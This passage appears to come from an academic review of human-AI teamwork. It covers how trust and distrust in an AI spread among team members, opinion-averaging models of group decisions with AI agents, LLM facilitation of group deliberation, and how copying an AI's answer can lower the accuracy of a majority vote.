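The quotation used as the paper's title suggests one explanation. The speaker treats the other team's distrust of its own AI as a sufficient reason to distrust it too. A team that criticises its own AI has no obvious motive to exaggerate, whereas a team that praises it may just be loyal. For example, a team might praise its AI 90% of the time if the AI were good and 60% of the time if it were poor. Praise would then be only 1.5 times as likely for a good AI as for a poor one, but criticism would be four times as likely for a poor AI as for a good one. A listener who suspects another team of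 loyalty to its AI would therefore ignore much of that team's praise but still believe its criticism.

These findings concern participants' attitudes to the AI. Distrust may have had much less effect on their behavior, because each role in such a mission depends on the others. A photographer who has lost faith in an AI pilot still needs it to fly the aircraft to the target. The photographer can ask more questions or check the AI's settings, but can't switch pilots.

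Distrust could therefore spread without harming the mission. *Wen Duan CV* lists another manuscript under review whose title, which begins "(Dis)Trust Contagion Without Performance Contagion", implies that result. Even then, performance would measure reliance only indirectly, because a team could photograph just as many targets while checking the AI's work twice as often.

Members of the research group have also looked for the effects of distrust in the team's actions. They record what two team members are doing at each second and calculate how much this helps to predict the state of the whole team. The more it helps, the stronger the pair's influence on the team. In one illustrative case, the influence of the photographer and navigator as a pair fell considerably after distrust spread, while that of the pilot and navigator grew.

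This shows a change in behaviour but does not establish that distrust caused it. The comparison used two missions by one team, so practice or a different route could also explain it. The measure also covers influence in general. A navigator may have less influence because others reject their instructions or because the pilot already knows what to do.

### Why distrust may spread more easily

Distrust spreads more strongly than trust, a pattern similar to the results for a single operator. In both cases, the pattern can occur even when people are not biased against machines.

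One reason criticism can change trust more than praise does is that trust often has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose a listener's trust in the AI starts at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the listener gives each colleague's opinion a weight of 0.3. An enthusiast who rates the AI at 1.0 raises the listener's trust to 0.86, while a critic who rates it at 0.2 lowers it to 0.62. The fall is three times as large as the rise, even though both opinions had the same weight. To test whether people are more receptive to criticism, researchers need praise and criticism that are equally far from the listener's initial opinion.

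A failure can also be stronger evidence about an AI's quality than a success. Suppose a good AI makes mistakes in 5% of cases and a poor one in 30%, and the listener initially considers both equally likely. One failure makes the poor AI six times as likely as the good one. One success makes the good AI only about 1.4 times as likely as the poor one, so it takes about six successes to cancel out one failure. A listener who reacts more strongly to a colleague's account of a failure may therefore be reasoning correctly.

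But this calculation treats the colleague's story as a randomly chosen case, and people tend to talk about the cases that went wrong. Suppose the colleague has used the AI 20 times and would mention any failure. They would have at least one failure to mention 64% of the time if the AI were good and 99.9% if it were poor. A listener who hears that it failed should then raise the probability that the AI is poor from 50% to 61%. Treating the story as a random case would raise it to 86%.

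If the same colleague has nothing to complain about after 20 uses, the AI is almost certainly the good one. This silence is much stronger evidence than the complaint would have been, but a listener can easily overlook it. Conversation therefore tends to spread distrust more than trust, even when everyone tells the truth.

Distrust may also last longer than trust once it has spread. A newcomer who believes undeserved praise will use the AI and soon see it fail, but one who believes undeserved criticism may avoid the AI and never see it succeed, as in the earlier example of the photocopier's sorter. An experiment in which everyone has to work with the AI would not show this difference, because participants see how it performs whatever they have heard.

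A difference between the spread of trust and the spread of distrust is hard to measure with 40 participants. Suppose researchers assign equal numbers of people to hear praise, neutral remarks or criticism. They would estimate the effect of praise by comparing the praise group with the neutral group, and the effect of criticism by comparing the neutral group with the criticism group. The uncertainty about the difference between these two effects is about 1.7 times the uncertainty about either effect alone, so measuring the difference as precisely would take three times as many people.

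People who work together influence one another, so their results are not fully independent. If all four people in each pair of linked teams were participants, 40 people would make only ten pairs, and one unusually persuasive person could affect a tenth of the data. Duan and colleagues (2026) found that distrust spreads more easily than trust. This is plausible, but the size of the difference and how far it extends to other tasks remain uncertain.

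### Shared words as a sign of influence

Researchers have also looked in conversations for evidence that trust and distrust spread. People who work together often start to use each other's words, which linguists call lexical alignment. If a colleague calls an AI "flaky" and the listener soon uses the same word, this might be an early sign that distrust has spread.

*Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) tested this idea with 42 participants in a resource-allocation game. Each participant worked with an AI and a confederate trained to express high, neutral or low trust. Lower trust was associated with more mirroring, which the researchers interpret as a response to uncertainty. Someone unsure what to think of an AI may repeat a teammate's words while trying to work out what the teammate means.

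A listener can therefore mirror a colleague's wording without agreeing with it. One who asks "Is it being flaky again?" may have accepted the colleague's complaint or may simply be asking about it. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the listener did next, such as whether the listener accepted the AI's next recommendation.

*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) provides further evidence that shared wording is a poor measure of trust, this time with an AI assistant. Participants rated their trust in the assistant with a six-item questionnaire. When the assistant was helpful, they trusted it more and adopted more of its terms for the main things they had to discuss. When it was unhelpful, they trusted it significantly less, but it still influenced the teams' choice of words and drew their attention to the parts of the task it mentioned.

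An AI can influence a team that does not trust it. If an assistant keeps mentioning fuel, for example, the team may spend its time discussing fuel and overlook the weather, even if nobody accepts the assistant's advice on how much to carry. Researchers would miss this influence if they relied on trust questionnaires or counts of accepted recommendations.

Participants also tended to regard the assistant as an outsider. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* suggests that an outsider AI may bring the human members closer together by creating a sense of "us vs. them". If so, complaining about an AI may help colleagues bond, however accurate it is, and a newcomer could gain acceptance by joining in. That would be a form of conformity, and it would again favour the spread of distrust. But this is only a proposed explanation, and the effect may be weaker in teams that treat the AI as a full member.

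### What a scripted colleague can show

A confederate makes the message consistent, so researchers can attribute a difference between groups to what the confederate expressed. Researchers can also separate the effect of praise from that of the good performance that would normally accompany it, by having the AI perform equally well in every group. Any difference in trust between the groups must then have another source.

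However, real colleagues explain their opinions and revise them. A real critic might admit after five good answers that the AI has improved, whereas a confederate instructed to express low trust throughout may keep complaining. Participants might then decide that the confederate is unreasonable, and the experiment would underestimate contagion. Or they might guess that the researchers want to see whether the complaints affect them and lower their ratings to match, and the experiment would overestimate it.

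In the reconnaissance simulation, a confederate can spread distrust by behaviour as well as by talk. If a confederate navigator showed distrust by sending an AI pilot its instructions late, the aircraft might reach the target at the wrong height. The photographer would then see an actual failure, and their loss of trust would be partly a reaction to the AI's performance. To measure the effect of talk alone, researchers have to keep the confederate from affecting that performance.

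The sample in *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* was also small. If the 42 participants were divided equally among high, neutral and low trust, each group had 14 people. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is large. The study could easily miss a moderate effect of a colleague's opinion, and an effect that reached significance would probably look larger than it was.

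A short experiment also cannot show whether contagion lasts. A newcomer may accept a colleague's complaint on the first day and discard it after a month of good results. Or the complaint may make checking the AI part of the team's routine, which continues long after people have forgotten the reason for it. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 empirical studies of human-AI teams, recommends giving priority to long-term studies in real settings. Such a study of contagion could record who talks to whom about the AI and then observe how each person uses it.

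### When to follow a colleague

Whether contagion improves calibration depends on how much of the AI's work the colleague has seen. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time. A newcomer has used it five times and had bad luck, while a regular user has used it 20 times with typical results. Each hears from one colleague, who rates the AI by the share of its answers that were right in the cases that colleague saw.

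| | Newcomer | Regular user |
|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 3 right out of 5 | 18 right out of 20 |
| Colleague's experience | 91 right out of 100 | 0 right out of 1 |
| Trust before the conversation | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Trust after averaging the two opinions | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Trust after adding up the cases | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Simply averaging one's own opinion of the AI with a colleague's helps a newcomer whose colleague has seen far more of the AI, but harms a regular user whose colleague has seen a single early failure. Both may trust their colleagues equally, so trust in a colleague does not guarantee well-calibrated trust in the AI.

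Suppose both listeners are right 70% of the time on their own and use the AI only if they think it does better than that. If they average, the newcomer starts to use the AI, and their accuracy rises from 70% to 90%. The regular user stops, and their accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. If they add up the cases instead, both use the AI. The regular user's trust still drops by four points, so a questionnaire would record some contagion even though their reliance does not change.

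Correlation neglect can make a single failure more damaging when people retell it. Suppose the regular user hears about a failure from several people, who all heard about it from the same colleague, and counts each telling as a separate failure. After five tellings, the user's trust is 18 / 25 = 0.72, so they keep using the AI. The sixth lowers it to 18 / 26 = 0.69, and they stop, although all six tellings describe the same failure. The user could avoid this mistake by asking each person whether they saw the failure themselves and how many times they have used the AI.

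## Groups that must agree on an answer with AI agents to consult

Some teams have to settle on a single answer, such as a hiring committee choosing a candidate or a medical team choosing a treatment. When such a team consults an AI, the AI's answer can influence the decision through members who never looked at it. Mathematical models of group opinion can estimate how much of the decision comes from the AI.

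### Agreement by repeated averaging

Ye, Bullo and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making*, build on a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each member starts with an opinion, such as the probability that a sonar image shows a mine. In every round, each member replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all current opinions, including their own:

xᵢ(k + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k)

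Here xᵢ(k) is member i's opinion after round k, and wᵢⱼ is the influence weight, the share that member j's opinion has in member i's revised opinion. The weights form a matrix like the earlier trust matrix, except that each row must add up to 1, so an operator who trusts two aids completely still cannot give both a weight of 1. The opinions in this model are about the answer itself, whereas in the model of two operators with shared drones, the operators exchange ratings of the machines.

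Suppose two operators and an AI judge a sonar image, with these weights.

| Who revises | Weight on operator 1 | Weight on operator 2 | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Operator 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| AI | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After one round, the AI's answer makes up 0.3 of operator 1's opinion and none of operator 2's. In the second round, operator 1 takes half of her own opinion, a fifth of operator 2's and another 0.3 directly from the AI, so the AI's share rises to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 = 0.45. Operator 2 takes half of operator 1's earlier opinion, so he now relies on the AI for 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 of his own, although he never consulted it.

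The next table follows their opinions if she starts at 0.20, he starts at 0.40 and the AI gives 0.90.

| Rounds | Her opinion | His opinion | AI's share in hers | AI's share in his |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Very many | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

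His opinion first falls as he moves towards her original view, then rises as the AI's answer reaches him through her. He could truthfully tell a researcher that he had not used the AI.

### Why an AI that never revises its answer fixes the consensus

Both operators eventually converge on the AI's answer, whatever their first opinions were. If D is the larger of their two distances from the AI's answer, her distance after one round is at most 0.7D, because the AI's answer makes up 0.3 of her new opinion. After another round, his distance is at most 0.5 × 0.7D + 0.5 × D = 0.85D, and hers is smaller. The larger distance therefore shrinks by at least 15% every two rounds and approaches zero.

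The size of the weight she gives the AI affects only how fast the group converges. If she gave the AI 0.01 and operator 2 the other 0.49, the AI would still determine the consensus, but its share would take nearly 140 rounds to reach one half. Ye and colleagues state the general result that a group converges on one member's initial position if only that member's influence reaches everyone, directly or through others.

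A short discussion ends before this happens. In the example, the AI's share in his opinion passes one half only in the fifth round. The AI may also revise its answer. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that when language models were told how friends, experts or other language models had supposedly answered the same yes-or-no questions, human experts influenced them more than other models did. If the AI in the example gave operator 1 a weight of 0.2 and kept 0.8 for itself, its share of the consensus would be 0.52 instead of 1.

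People may also hold on to their first opinions. Askarisichani, Bullo and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive models for human–AI nexus in group decision making*, a review by members of the same research group, favour a model by Friedkin and Johnsen that adds this attachment:

xᵢ(k + 1) = (1 − wᵢᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(k) + wᵢᵢ xᵢ(0)

The weight that members give themselves now also sets how much of their first opinion, xᵢ(0), is included in their new opinion in every round. With the weights above, half of each operator's new opinion is always the opinion they started with. The AI's share then settles at 0.21 in her opinion and 0.07 in his, however long they talk. Their opinions end at 0.37 and 0.39, so neither would report a mine if the threshold were 0.5, whereas under DeGroot's rule both eventually would.

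According to a review by Askarisichani and colleagues, this is the only model of its kind whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained series of experiments with people. Friedkin co-developed the model and co-wrote the review, so independent tests would be valuable.

### Thirty teams and four AI agents

Ye and colleagues studied how groups use AI agents. They gave 30 teams of four people 45 multiple-choice questions each, with four options per question, on subjects such as history and science. Members first answered alone, in 30 seconds. They then saw one another's answers and discussed them by text chat for another 30 seconds. In the next 15 seconds they could agree to consult one of four AI agents, and they had 45 seconds to submit a final answer. If they failed to agree on an answer, they were marked wrong. The screen then showed the correct answer.

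Each agent had a fixed accuracy between 60% and 90%. The teams knew only that every agent was right at least half the time, so they had to learn how accurate each one was by consulting it.

A correct answer earned 4 points, a wrong one lost 1 point, and each consultation deducted 1 point. A team whose own answer is right with probability *p* can therefore expect 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points. If it adopts the answer of an agent that is right with probability *g*, it can expect 3*g* − 2(1 − *g*) = 5*g* − 2. Consulting raises the expected score on the current question only if the agent's chance of being right is more than 20 percentage points higher than the team's. The team's own chance must therefore be below 70% to justify consulting an agent that is right 90% of the time, and below 40% for one that is right 60% of the time.

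Teams consulted an agent about 25.7% of the time. After every five questions, each member divided 100 chips among the four people on the team, including themselves, to show how much each had influenced their final answers. Members also rated the accuracy of all four agents, so the experiment recorded both what people thought of the agents and whether they used them.

Askarisichani and colleagues report that people in their experiments judged their teammates accurately but had difficulty judging the AI agents. Members with more expertise or more confidence received more influence. The weakest performers were worse at recognising the experts and tended to rate everyone about the same.

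The charge for consulting agents may explain much of the difference between judging people and judging agents. Members saw every teammate's answer to all 45 questions without a charge. At a consultation rate of 25.7%, a team would consult agents about 12 times in total, or three times per agent. An agent with 90% accuracy gets three questions right in a row 73% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy does so 22% of the time, so three answers are weak evidence of how accurate an agent is.

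Askarisichani and colleagues attribute the lack of consultation to risk aversion and conclude that teams explored the agents too little. A team that finds an agent that is right 90% of the time, rather than 75%, gains an average of 0.75 points at every later consultation, so early exploration can be worthwhile even on questions where the team is fairly confident.

### Predicting when a team would consult

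Ye and colleagues compared four models of the teams' choices. At the first decision, a team had eight options, since it could give one of the four answers or consult one of the four agents.

The Bayesian model estimates each person's and each agent's accuracy from their record and combines the answers as if they were independent. Suppose one member is right 90% of the time and chooses answer A, while three members who are each right half the time choose B. The model gives A and B equal probability. The influence model uses the chips instead of the record. It calculates each member's centrality, which is their share of the consensus under DeGroot's rule, and adds up the centralities of the members who chose each answer. If the most accurate member has a centrality of 0.4, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.6.

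The other two models add prospect theory, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge probabilities. In a simple case where losses count three times as much as gains and nothing else changes, a team should consult an agent that is right 60% of the time only if the team's own chance of being right is below 34%, instead of 40%. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, the limit rises from 70% to 73%. Loss aversion alone therefore discourages teams from consulting poor agents but slightly encourages them to consult good ones.

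Ye and colleagues fitted the prospect-theory settings to each team's first 30 questions and tested all the models on the last 15. On their main measure of error, random guessing scored 2.08, the Bayesian model 1.08 and the influence model 1.14. Adding prospect theory roughly halved the two models' errors, to 0.55 and 0.57. They conclude that teams considered risk as well as expertise.

However, that measure penalises confident mistakes only lightly. It compares each prediction with the most similar set of probabilities in which the team's actual choice comes top. With two options, a model that gives 90% to the wrong one scores 0.69, almost the same as a model that gives 60% to the right one (0.67). An appendix reports the ordinary logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes fully. Converting that score back into a probability gives the typical chance that each model assigned to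 the team's choice.

| Model | First decision (8 options) | Answer after consulting (4 options) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.5% | 25% |
| Bayesian | 28% | 61% |
| Influence | 31% | 55% |
| Bayesian with prospect theory | 31% | – |
| Influence with prospect theory | 33% | – |
| Members' answers only (Bayesian) | – | 24% |
| Agent's answer only (Bayesian) | – | 53% |

All four models of the first decision did much better than chance, but prospect theory improved this score by only two or three percentage points. The evidence that expertise and influence shape a team's choice is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular account of risk.

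Teams relied heavily on an agent once they had consulted it (last column). The members' first answers alone predicted the final answer no better than chance, while the agent's answer alone predicted it almost as well as the full models did. In the influence model, the best-fitting weight on the agent was 0.9. If a team rates an agent's accuracy at 0.7, the agent's answer counts for 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while four unanimous members together count for 0.1.

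Ye and colleagues infer that teams consulted only when they were unsure, and then placed great trust in the reply. This is plausible because the cost gave confident teams little reason to ask. A direct test would compare how divided the members' first answers were on questions with and without a consultation. The weight of 0.9 is weak evidence of how a confident team would treat unrequested advice.

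Askarisichani and colleagues call the result over-reliance, because teams found it hard to reject an agent's wrong answer when a member might have had the right one. Following the agent is usually sensible if all four members disagree. But if two members who are each right half the time agree on one answer, and the other two members choose two other options, the pair's agreement is as strong as evidence from an agent that is right 75% of the time and picks the fourth option. Giving the agent a weight of 0.9 would nearly always override the pair.

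### Whether groups rely on AI more than individuals do

Groups might catch errors that individuals miss, but experiments have had mixed results on whether groups rely on AI less. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI to assess whether defendants would reoffend. Groups made fairer decisions by one criterion, equal accuracy, and gave the AI more credit when their decisions were right. *When in Doubt!* (Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2024) reports that the groups in that study also over-relied on the AI more than individuals did, without necessarily performing better.

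Natali (2026) reports the opposite tendency for logic puzzles solved with a simulated chatbot. Participants' perceptions and error rates suggested that groups relied on the AI less than individuals did and gave it a more peripheral role. The AI improved the results of both individuals and groups, especially those who did poorly without it.

Both results could occur if groups amplify whatever most of their members would do alone. If three people decide by majority and each would independently accept a piece of wrong advice with probability 0.3, the group accepts it with probability 0.22. If each member's probability is 0.7, the group's is 0.78. People can check the answer to a logic puzzle, so most may notice an error, but they cannot check whether a defendant will reoffend. This explanation is a guess, since the two studies also differed in other ways.

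Salimzadeh and Gadiraju studied how the task affects reliance. They asked 128 pairs of people to find the most efficient of ten travel routes in three scenarios. Partners first answered alone, then discussed their answers, received an AI recommendation and agreed on a final choice. The AI was right in two of the three scenarios. Some pairs knew exact values for factors such as traffic and weather, while others had only ranges or probabilities.

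| | Exact information | Uncertain information |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 87% | 45% |
| Final answers that were right | 91% | 51% |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 65% | 43% |

Pairs with uncertain information agreed with the AI less often, but it may have influenced them more, which would fit Ye and colleagues' view that groups turn to an AI when they are unsure. As in the gauge-monitoring experiments, agreement alone does not show reliance. If the AI had no influence, people who are right 87% of the time would still match it on about 58% of tasks, and people who are right 45% of the time would match it on about 30%. Actual agreement exceeded these rough baselines by 7 points with exact information and 13 points with uncertain information.

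Even so, those pairs followed the AI's advice too rarely. Copying it every time would have raised their accuracy from 51% to 67%. They matched its answer on only 43% of tasks, so they must have rejected correct advice on at least 24% of tasks. Some of the improvement over their first answers may also have come from discussing the problem, which every pair did.

People who work alone can get some of the benefits of a group by asking a colleague. Lu, Wang and Yin (2023), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found that when people could choose when to ask a peer for a second opinion, asking could reduce their over-reliance on AI, in some cases without making them reject more of its good advice.

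### Language models that join the discussion

The agents in Ye and colleagues' experiment could only supply an answer, but a language model can also follow a conversation and help a group use what its members know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this with 138 groups of three people, who chose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each member saw some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling these facts.

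In two-thirds of the groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to contribute and argued for an alternative when a consensus formed quickly. The model was not given the best candidate. In some of these groups it acted as a shared facilitator, and in others it messaged each member privately.

All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without a facilitator and 56.5% of the groups with one, whether it was shared or private. Groups with a shared facilitator also revealed more private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7.

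A facilitator like this can improve a decision without anyone relying on its judgement, because it has no answer for them to accept. However, part of the gain may come simply from more groups reaching agreement. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, so one in which two people chose the right candidate and the third did not counted as a failure. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with a facilitator. Comparing only the groups that agreed would help separate better judgement from greater unanimity.

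*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and Hofman, 2025), an earlier and larger experiment, found no such gain. It assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that each chose a city for a sporting event. Groups had GPT-4o as a facilitator, a human facilitator, a single message encouraging them to share information, or no help. Facilitation had no significant effect on the final decision. The researchers suggest this is because even a substantial increase in sharing left groups without some of the facts they needed.

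Their groups had about five members, compared with three in Córdova and colleagues' study, so more people had to contribute before the group had all the information. Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model, GPT-5. They estimated that the odds of success with either kind of facilitator were 2.7 times as high as without one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 6.28, so the true benefit could be small.

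A person deciding alone can also feel pressure to agree with several AIs. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people over-relied on a panel of AIs when its members largely agreed, and a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform.

### When copying an AI makes a vote less accurate

A group vote works well partly because members make different mistakes. If three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. Suppose an AI announces its answer before the vote, and each person independently either copies it or keeps their own answer.

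| AI's accuracy | Nobody copies | Each copies half the time | Everyone always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 74% | 70% |
| 80% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 87% | 90% |

In the first row, copying leaves each person's accuracy at 70% but lowers the group's. When the AI is wrong, several people make the same mistake, and the majority can no longer correct it. If each person copies half the time, copying lowers the group's accuracy unless the AI is right at least about 76% of the time, which is more often than any single member.

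Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, in *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, analyse this problem for any number of people and options. Each person forms an opinion, sees the AI's choice and copies it with probability π. The option with the most votes wins. Δp is how much more likely the average person is to choose the right answer than a given wrong one before seeing the AI's choice. If the AI backs a wrong answer, the right answer's expected lead over it per voter is (1 − π)Δp − π. This is positive only if π is below Δp / (1 + Δp).

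With Δp = 0.3, the limit is about 23%. If people copy more often than that, the group can be expected to settle on a wrong answer from the AI. In the three-person example, Δp is 0.4 and the limit is 29%, so copying half the time is well above it.

Below the limit, Karge and colleagues calculate a guaranteed minimum chance that the group is right. In their example, 50 people choose among three options with Δp = 0.3, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The guaranteed minimum is 78.9% if nobody copies the AI and 82.7% if each person copies it with probability 5%. In a companion workshop paper, *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation*, the minimum falls to 15.9% when the AI is right only 20% of the time and people copy it with probability 10%.

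These figures are lower bounds, and the real chances can be much higher. If people choose the right answer 53% of the time and each wrong one 23% of the time, which fits Δp = 0.3, the group of 50 is right about 99% of the time, both without copying and with 5% copying of the good AI. With 10% copying of the bad AI, the group is still right just over 90% of the time, if the AI's errors fall equally on the two wrong answers. Copying the bad AI therefore reduces accuracy, but by far less than the drop in the guarantee suggests. The workshop paper's formula also gives a lower guarantee when people copy an AI that is always right, which the paper attributes to a worst-case assumption in the original voting model.

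The guarantee is even less informative for the small crews in most studies of human-machine teams. With three options and Δp = 0.3, it falls below zero for any group of fewer than 16 people, even when nobody copies the AI. For a small crew, it is better to calculate the chances directly, as in the three-person table, from records of how often each member and the AI have been right.
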